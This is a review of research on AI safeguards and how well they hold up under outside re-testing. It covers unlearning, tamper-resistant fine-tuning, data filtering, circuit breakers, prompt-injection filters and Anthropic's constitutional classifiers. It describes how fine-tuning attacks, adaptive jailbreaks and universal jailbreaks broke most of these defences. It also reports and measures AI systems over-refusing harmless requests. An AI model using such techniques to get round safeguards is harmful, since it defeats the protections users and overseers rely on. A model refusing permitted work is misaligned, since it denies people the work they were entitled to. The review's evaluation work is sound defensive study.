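RepSelect finds the dominant directions in the training signal and shrinks the update along them. On all 15 combinations of three models and five subjects, it reduced answer probability after retraining by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did, with a median of 10. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 to 2% of the original. The ratios are large partly because the rivals achieved little within the allowance. If a rival lowers a probability from 50% to 49%, a method that lowers it to 40% has a ratio of 10. On one subject, harmful answers about animals, RepSelect reduced the probability per token by about 13%, which over a 50-token answer would leave about 0.1% of the original probability.

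Methods that disrupt Wikipedia passages equally may differ on other text, and a method could still damage neighbouring subjects. The evidence on adaptive attacks is also weak. Sondej and colleagues designed an attack that exploits knowledge of RepSelect, but it recovered less than ordinary retraining did. The attack raised Llama's answer probability on biology questions from 1.7% to 2.3%, while retraining raised it to 3.3%. They conclude that knowing the defence gives no advantage, but the result may only mean that this attack was poor, since an attacker who knows the defence can still use ordinary retraining. Tramèr and colleagues had found many poor adaptive attacks in papers on image classifiers.

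Outsiders have tested a close relative. Sondej and Yang's earlier method, CIR, also removes dominant directions from each update, and Xiao and colleagues added it to an existing method called MLP Breaking:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy after retraining: cybersecurity | Biology | Years | MMLU (original 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% | 58.7% to 61.8% |
| with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% to 65.0% |
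| with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% | 63.8% to 64.7% |

CIR made forgetting more durable and almost eliminated the MMLU loss, so its advantage over the plain method held in this test. This lends some support to RepSelect, though RepSelect itself was not re-tested. Fan and colleagues had applied sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique, to make unlearning harder to reverse, and reported consistent improvements in durability. Xiao and colleagues found that its gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability.

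Xiao and colleagues' own addition, MCU, keeps the forget loss from acting on the dominant directions. It helped most when combined with CIR. Without CIR, it lowered RMU's accuracy after retraining by only about 1 point on cybersecurity and biology. The combined method was sensitive to its settings on biology. Avoiding two directions instead of eight raised accuracy after retraining from 26.4% to 36.7%, which was worse than CIR alone. No other team has yet tested MCU's gains over CIR or RepSelect's gains over its rivals.

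## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

Fine-tuning on ten texts brought back most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and train further on any data. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses it or filter its inputs and outputs. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies. Private models face a similar risk, because their weights may be stolen and some companies let customers fine-tune them.

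A tamper-resistant safeguard should keep working after someone has retrained the model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, set out four conditions for one:

- An attacker needs many more training steps to make the model harmful.
- The model stays about as good as before at harmless tasks.
- The protection covers harmful material that the developer did not use in building it.
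- Users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

Safeguards are hard to make durable without a large safety tax. If the tax did not matter, a developer could replace all the parameters with random numbers, which would leave an attacker nothing to recover.

### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues' own method, RepNoise, trains the model to minimise

loss on harmless text + α × distance between harmful text's hidden states and random noise − β × loss on harmful text

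In RepNoise's loss, the middle term scrambles the hidden states that lead to harmful answers, and the last term makes those answers less likely. Unlike RMU, RepNoise acts on every layer of the model, on the theory that information removed at every depth is harder to recover.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and a classifier rated the model's replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack. With the RepNoise defense, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Extra safety training gave no protection. They also state that RepNoise does not degrade general capability, which would mean a safety tax of about zero.

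### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, borrowed the idea of adversarial training from image classifiers. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), first pushes the hidden states of hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. It then repeats three steps 750 times:

1. Simulate an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
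2. At points along the way, measure how well the attacked model can predict other hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

In symbols, TAR looks for the parameters θ that minimise

λ₁ × average over attacks of L₁(θ after the attack) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

where L₁ is low if the attack has failed, L₂ is low if the model still handles harmless text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. Mądry and colleagues' formula for images looks for the worst permitted change. TAR averages over a few sampled attacks instead, so an attack unlike those may get through. An exact gradient would also have to pass back through all 64 steps, which is too expensive, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the parameters.

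When Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L₁ that raised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They therefore switched to an L₁ that rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. In their tests, this held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

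The table shows their results for biosecurity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General accuracy is the score on MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous material. Hazardous accuracy is the score on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Safeguard | General accuracy | Hazardous accuracy | Hazardous accuracy after fine-tuning attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
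| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| First stage of TAR only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR, smaller λ₁ | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR was far more durable than the earlier methods, but it had a safety tax of 12.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU. TAR's average tax across biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity was 10.6 points. The paper reports this loss and calls it a trade-off, though its abstract describes the method as "preserving benign capabilities". The version with a smaller λ₁ seems better, since the final version lost another 7.8 points of general accuracy to lower accuracy on hazardous knowledge by 4.7 points.

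The biosecurity test consisted of 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. Twenty of them used the same collection of biology texts with different training settings, so the attacks were less varied than one might expect from their number.

Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed several weaknesses in TAR. Its resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main parameters unchanged. It also depended on which attacks the developers had simulated in training. One attack raised accuracy on hazardous questions to 58.7%, and adding a related attack to the training cut that to 29.7%. When TAR did block an attack, the model usually lost its general ability too. The researchers consider this the attacker's problem, but an honest user whose data happened to include some hazardous text would also end up with a poor model. Fine-tuning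 on economics texts worked normally, raising accuracy on economics questions by 5 points and on hazardous ones by only 2.

A second version of TAR, which protects refusals instead of suppressing knowledge, did less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Before fine-tuning, however, they succeeded more often against TAR (31.4% versus 14.7%), and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. In the same comparison, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against RepNoise after fine-tuning, though it was applied to a different base model. This was an early sign that RepNoise's protection might not extend beyond its own test.

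### The same attacks, run five times

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested both defences on the developers' published models. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break many of the image defences, was a co-author. The team used the developers' code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they reshuffled for each of five runs.

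The published figures for both methods replicated, in that they fell within the range of the new results, but that range was wide. At two of the three learning rates that Rosati and colleagues used, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended model. For TAR, each of three attacks raised hazardous accuracy above 60% in at least one run. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. An attacker can rerun a failed attack, so a defence that fails in one run out of five offers little protection.

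Qi and colleagues then made other small changes:

- **Software.** A widely used fine-tuning program broke both defences more reliably than the developers' own code. RepNoise's attack code contained a mistake, because it trained the model to predict the question and blank filler as well as the answer.
- **Training schedule.** TAR made the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which seemed to damage the whole model. A schedule that kept those steps stable consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge, at about the same computing cost.
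- **Question format.** The first published TAR model scored about 25% on hazardous questions in the standard test. When the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.
- **Harmless data.** Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's harmful answers. TAR's hazardous knowledge also largely returned after training on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. Neither method had really removed the information.

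The instability resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. It may also explain why the attacks that TAR blocked tended to ruin the model's general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues designed their loss to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps, yet much of the protection still seems to have come from those steps.

In the RepNoise evaluation, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence, so the evaluation gave little evidence that RepNoise protects against unfamiliar harmful material.

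Averaging the results also made TAR look safer. Only two of the 26 attacks were parameter-efficient, a type that both teams found could largely break TAR. If two attacks restored hazardous accuracy to 70% and the other 24 left it at 32%, the average would be 35%, close to TAR's published figure, even though an attacker who tried all 26 would succeed.

### The wider test of general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the tax on hazardous-knowledge removal with multiple-choice questions. Qi and colleagues added tests that require longer answers. These are their results for the second TAR model, which the developers released to fix the weakness to the chat format:

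| Test | Original model | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

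The safety tax is about 11 points on MMLU, in line with the original paper, but about 70 on GSM8K. The model often wrote nonsense, which its MMLU score did not reflect. It also garbled its answers to basic biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", more so than the first version had. These figures favor TAR, because a small change in the prompt affected the model's results and the researchers reported the better of the two. TAR made the model more resistant to one kind of misuse but also weakened its existing refusals, which made it less safe in other areas.

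### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of the criticism in a revised version of their paper. They found that TAR was weak against the chat format because the retain set accidentally included hazardous material, which they removed before retraining the models. They also found that their software had ignored the setting meant to vary the order of the data, so they had tested TAR only on orders already used in training.

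With that error fixed, they confirmed that resistance varies at 1,000 steps but reported that it stays consistent for 500 steps under nearly all their attacks. The revised paper claims resistance for "hundreds" of steps; according to Qi and colleagues, the earlier version claimed up to 5,000.

RepNoise's claim failed because repeating the original attack was enough to undo the protection. TAR's claim to withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps also failed. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so they did not directly test its narrower claim about 500. That claim still comes with the much larger safety tax, though, and an attacker has no reason to stop at 500 steps. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning because a single measurement at the end may not show when a defence failed.

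### TamperBench

Re-testing two defences could not show whether other defences had the same problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best last only several hundred.

TamperBench tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal signals without training. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. This is much closer to what a determined attacker would do than testing a fixed list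 of settings.

The search counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this cap, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18%, down from 59%. Such a model complies with every request but may be too damaged to give useful help. The cap is approximate because Hossain and colleagues used only 560 questions, which gives a score of 45% a sampling margin of about 4 points, nearly as much as the permitted fall of 4.5 points.

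Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and reflected whether an answer was specific and convincing as well as whether the model refused. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and a version defended with CRL, a relative of circuit breakers, reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR still scored only 24% when another model graded the answers by their content.

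TAR looked better with a different automatic judge, averaging 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of this advantage may reflect lost ability, because a model that writes poor answers also writes unconvincing harmful ones. TamperBench measures refusals, so it does not directly test TAR's main claim about hazardous knowledge.

The team also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, but the attacks still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70. CTRL's technique may not have caused the lost ability, since ordinary training on the same mixture of data did similar damage.

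These defences had been tested with the settings from their original papers, so poor tuning might have explained the failures. Hossain and colleagues checked this for Booster and a version of TAR by searching for better settings against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning cut Booster's harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 and reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases. But full-strength attacks still raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 in every case. These results rule the methods out as protection for a model that anyone can download, though they don't refute the narrower claims for several defences that their developers designed only for weaker attackers.

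Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that took the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

### Filtering the training data

These methods are all meant to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead kept hazardous biology out of the training data. They first searched the documents for a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks, and a small classifier determined which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

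"Deep Ignorance" trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text related to biothreats. The strictest filter dropped every document that a word list flagged, about 8% of the main training set, instead of having a classifier review them first. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand, but only about 0.05% of the amount of text used to train the model.

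O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. If this holds, filtering offers far more durable protection than TAR at almost no tax. But the evidence comes from short-question tests of small models that had not been trained as chatbots, whereas TAR's largest losses appeared in longer answers. The finding also doesn't cover neighbouring subjects. The team deliberately erred towards removing too much, so the filter also discarded some harmless biology. A developer who finds a gap in the filter has to train a new model to close it.

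The comparison with other defences used circuit breakers, alone and combined with further adversarial training. It left out TAR, which O'Brien and colleagues considered resource-intensive and delicate. Earlier tests had found TAR weak and damaging.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with this, but no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes a related objection to testing safeguards by retraining, which is that people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with much less effort, without changing the weights.

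TamperBench did not cover filtered models, and the favourable results for filtering come from its developers. They have released their models and code, so other teams can run the repeated attacks and wider ability tests that exposed the problems with TAR.

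## Refusal training and jailbreak defences under re-test, 2023 to 2026

Most chatbot users can only send the model messages, not retrain it. To stop them from getting harmful answers, developers use refusal training, filters and defensive prompts. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of answers, rewarding it for preferring the refusal. A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that reads the user's message, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classes as harmful. A defensive prompt is an instruction added to every conversation, such as a reminder to behave responsibly.

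Refusal training can lower a model's benchmark scores and make it refuse harmless requests. A filter does not change the model's abilities, but it needs extra computation and blocks some harmless requests. A defensive prompt adds almost no computation, but it can also make the model too cautious.

### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of 0%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, use a measure for filters that exposes this:

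discrimination = share of harmful requests blocked − share of harmless requests blocked

A filter that blocks everything scores 100% − 100% = 0, the same as one that blocks nothing.

Some training methods make models more likely to refuse harmless requests. *X-Boundary* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with several standard methods to resist jailbreaks spread over a conversation. Every method reduced attack success but also raised over-refusal from 13.67% to more than 40% on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning also cut the mathematics and coding scores of three models by 3% to 7%. *X-Boundary* argues that an attack success rate means little at such levels of over-refusal, because the model may be rejecting requests indiscriminately. The paper proposes a rival method, which creates an incentive to present the standard ones unfavourably.

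Ordinary benchmarks miss most refusals of harmless prompts because few of their questions look dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defensive prompts, Self-Reminder and RPO. With either one, the model refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions, so these benchmarks alone would have suggested a safety tax close to zero. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones, the refusal rate was 12.2% with no defence. Self-Reminder raised it by 8.3 percentage points and RPO by 16.1.

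*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that tests such as XSTest, PHTest and OR-Bench score each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a model that answers a harmless request would refuse the same request if it were worded slightly differently.

The result can also depend on what counts as a refusal. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compared its own safety method with ordinary safety fine-tuning on the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench:

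| Model | Full answer | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

If only full refusals count, ordinary fine-tuning added 13.7 points of over-refusal and UpSafe°C added 3.9. If partial refusals count too, the figures are 12.4 and 11.4, and UpSafe°C's advantage almost disappears. Partial refusals were typically about 2,200 characters long, compared with 48 for full ones, so many may have contained a useful answer, though the paper acknowledges that length doesn't prove this. On a second set of prompts, UpSafe°C had a clear advantage under both counts.

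### How circuit breakers work

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) claimed to prevent harmful outputs "without sacrificing utility". They argued that refusal training only teaches a model to begin a refusal, so an attacker who gets past that point can still reach the hidden states that produce harmful text. Circuit breakers change those states, much as RMU does in unlearning.

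The method trains on examples of harmful text and a retain set of harmless text, and minimises

c₁ × max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + c₂ × ‖h_new − h_old‖ on the retain set

where h_old is a hidden state in the original model and h_new is the same state in the model being trained. The cosine, cos, compares the directions of the two. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If h_old is (3, 4), training might move h_new to (4, −3), because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Later layers can't use the new state to continue the harmful answer, and the text usually breaks down. The weight c₁ falls during training while c₂ rises, until both are equal.

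Because the method trains on harmful outputs and not on attacks, Zou and colleagues expected it to work however an attacker obtained those outputs. Their results seemed to support this:

| | Mistral-7B | with adversarial training | with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
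| Refusals on real user conversations (WildChat) | 2.0% | not given | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The benchmark scores hardly changed, but over-refusal on Llama-3 nearly tripled, adding 4 refusals per 100 conversations. The phrase "without sacrificing utility" omits this increase. Zou and colleagues also put XSTest in the retain set, so a low over-refusal score on that test would be weak evidence for their method.

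Circuit breakers still appear to carry a smaller safety tax than refusal training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) measured over-refusal on Llama-3-8B at 16.5% with circuit breakers and 39.5% with refusal training. The figures were 17.0% and 51.0% on Llama-2-7B, and 27.0% and 33.0% on Mistral-7B. The paper proposes a competing method, which did worse than circuit breakers on both Llama models, so there was little incentive to favour circuit breakers in the comparison.

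### What re-tests of circuit breakers found

The safety figures did not hold up under re-test. In one of the original tests, the attacker could change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model without any limit, yet succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious because an attack with no limit should almost always succeed against an image classifier. They made two simple changes to the developers' test, and the rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also checked several responses to each question instead of one, both rates reached 100%.

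That result has limited practical meaning, because Schwinn and Geisler call the threat model unrealistic for private models, whose users can't access the internal numbers, and because the same attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. But the result showed that the original test had been too weak to support the reported figures.

Attacks in ordinary text then succeeded too. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) raised attack success on the protected Llama-3 model from 2% to 23%, and to 50% in its strongest setting. The model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the successes may have been little use to an attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, reached 100% attack success on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests the developers had used.

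The claim therefore failed, although nobody disputed the utility benchmark scores. Zou and colleagues had tried many kinds of attack, but they used a fixed set of attacks to choose the method's settings. None of their attacks broke the defence, whereas later, better-tuned ones did.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, in a study released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already reported similar results in a smaller 2025 study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, in which they bypassed all eight defences they tested more than 50% of the time.

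Nasr and colleagues chose recent defences to cover four approaches: defensive prompts, training on known attacks, filters, and checks that depend on a secret. The sample wasn't random, so it can't show what proportion of all defences would fail. They also left out systems in which an AI agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Fixing the plan in advance protects these systems but makes them less useful, because it limits the range of tasks they can do.

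The re-test used benchmarks or settings from the original papers for five of the defences. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers and 98% against RPO, the defensive prompt that had also added 16 points of over-refusal. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, failed in every case. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which has a similar aim, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but it missed every one in the re-test.

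The other seven protect AI agents against prompt injection. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent carries out office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is the one supplied with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 75% | 28% | 99% |
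| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Secret check | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The defences that left the agent's usefulness intact gave almost no protection. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but 71% still succeeded, and the agent's task completion rate fell by 35 percentage points. The title of the PIGuard paper promises to reduce "overdefense" (false alarms on harmless inputs) "for free", but a good deal of it evidently remained. Still, with all four models in the study, PIGuard let through fewer attacks than Protect AI, and the agent completed at least as many tasks.

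### Human testers and automated graders

A determined attacker could exceed the 71%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated attack shared 29 scenarios, which covered all the agent defences. At least one participant succeeded in every shared scenario, while the automated search, with up to 800 attempts at each, succeeded in 69%.

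That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them took part and the search ran only once per scenario. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Human testing is a useful addition to automated testing, but the contest doesn't show that a typical expert beats a program.

The study also warns against relying on automated graders. An attack program optimised for a grader's score may end up fooling the grader instead of beating the defence. During the work on StruQ, the program scored highly in a way that had little to do with the defence's robustness. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

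### Tests that stop after one turn

A strong attack can still give a misleading result if the test ends too early. The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, presented at ICML 2026) tested AI agents in 21 scenarios against an AI attacker that could learn from earlier replies. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the first turn counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

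Adaptation may not explain all of that rise. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so each round was a new attempt. An attack with a 1% success rate has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁵), even if the attacker learns nothing. The benchmark shows that one-turn scores understate the risk from a persistent attacker, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from learning.

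It also shows that the choice of a few scenarios can determine which model looks safer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the rate was 60% for Claude and 7% for GPT-5.4.

Conversations with several turns, in which the model remembers earlier messages, give attackers further opportunities. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defences, previously evaluated mainly with single messages, by having hired experts converse with the protected models. The experts succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks. They also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from a model that had undergone RMU. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations, so a multi-turn success doesn't refute it. But people rarely stop after one turn with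 a chatbot, so a reader who misses this limit will overestimate the protection.

### Refusals credited to the wrong component

When a filter guards a model that has had refusal training, either one can stop a harmful request. Most papers report only the combined result and credit it to the filter. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by searching stored responses for the filter's fixed refusal message, and calculated

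filter's share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals)

They tested one text filter, WildGuard, with two models and 100 harmful requests per setting:

| What the filter read | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
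| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An ordinary results table would describe all three settings the same way. The third can't occur in real use, because the test software gives the filter plain text that the attacker never sent. Attack success was 1% in that setting, compared with 25% to 48% when the filter read what the attacker had sent. The fault is easy to copy, since Zhang and colleagues found it in several publicly released test programs. Correcting the fault for another defence, ECSO, shrank the largest measured benefit from 63 points to 3, which was not statistically significant.

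The share of harmful requests a filter blocks doesn't show how much harm it prevents. A blocked request never reaches the model, so finding out whether the model would have refused anyway requires a separate run without the filter. On Qwen3-VL-8B, WildGuard blocked all 100 plain harmful requests, but attack success fell only from 3% to 0%, because the model already refused nearly all of them. On Pixtral-12B, which usually answered harmful requests, a filter that can read images cut attack success from 60% to 2% for requests placed in an image. Two text-only filters left it at about 60%.

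The same problem could affect any test with a fixed attack. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested a useless defence on that model with the fixed attack would have measured an attack success rate of 0%.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

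Filters have done better when a company has trained them for a narrow field and tested them at length. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. A language model uses the list to write many examples of harmless and harmful text, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

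Anthropic mainly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to most of the questions in a dangerous field. It offered up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten test questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

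The human testers attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The paper's summary reports the low overhead of a later version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The evidence for that version's safety came from automated attacks, not human testers. Anthropic reports that the success rate of these attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The baseline model already had refusal training, so the fall is attributable to the classifiers.

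The 0.38-point increase represents 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and that version covered only chemical weapons. A version of the improved system with the prototype's wider constitution had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Refusals also increased more noticeably on chemistry questions, so students and chemists would be refused more often than the average suggests.

The automated grader was a weak point here too. The highest-scoring reports often contained long answers that the grader rewarded more for volume than for useful detail, which made the attackers look more successful than they were.

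### The cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to lower the tax and fix weaknesses that further testing had exposed. The old output classifier checked answers without the questions that led to them, which attackers could exploit. The new "exchange" classifier evaluates both together. This change alone increased compute by half, so the team first screened all traffic with a lighter classifier and sent only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening by applying a simple formula to hidden states that the chatbot has already computed, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

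| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. This fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

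The size of the fall in over-refusal depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. Compared with the 0.073% rate of the first-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third. Outsiders can't check either figure because they don't have Anthropic's traffic.

The improvement in safety is also less certain than the table suggests. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first-generation system and 1 in 198,000 queries to the final version. At the first-generation rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions and rewards also changed between the two tests. However, the figures give no sign that the cheaper final version is less safe.

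Attackers have jailbroken both generations. In the later tests, four jailbreaks got answers to every target question from the first-generation system, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. On 17 February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The attack produces universal jailbreaks.

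The claim of strong protection with a low safety tax has partly held up. Breaking the system takes far more work than breaking most of the academic defences did, and its developers measured over-refusal on real traffic. Outsiders have not yet tested how much better the successor is than the first generation.

### The cost in a released product

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how the safety tax can rise again after release. At the launch, an Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that the company recognised some harmless requests would initially be blocked. For biology, Anthropic started with a very broad classifier so that it could offer the model while it continued work on the safeguards.

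Days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak, which it described as narrow and of little consequence, and acknowledged that many users found the existing safeguards too broad. Anthropic later restored the model with an added classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

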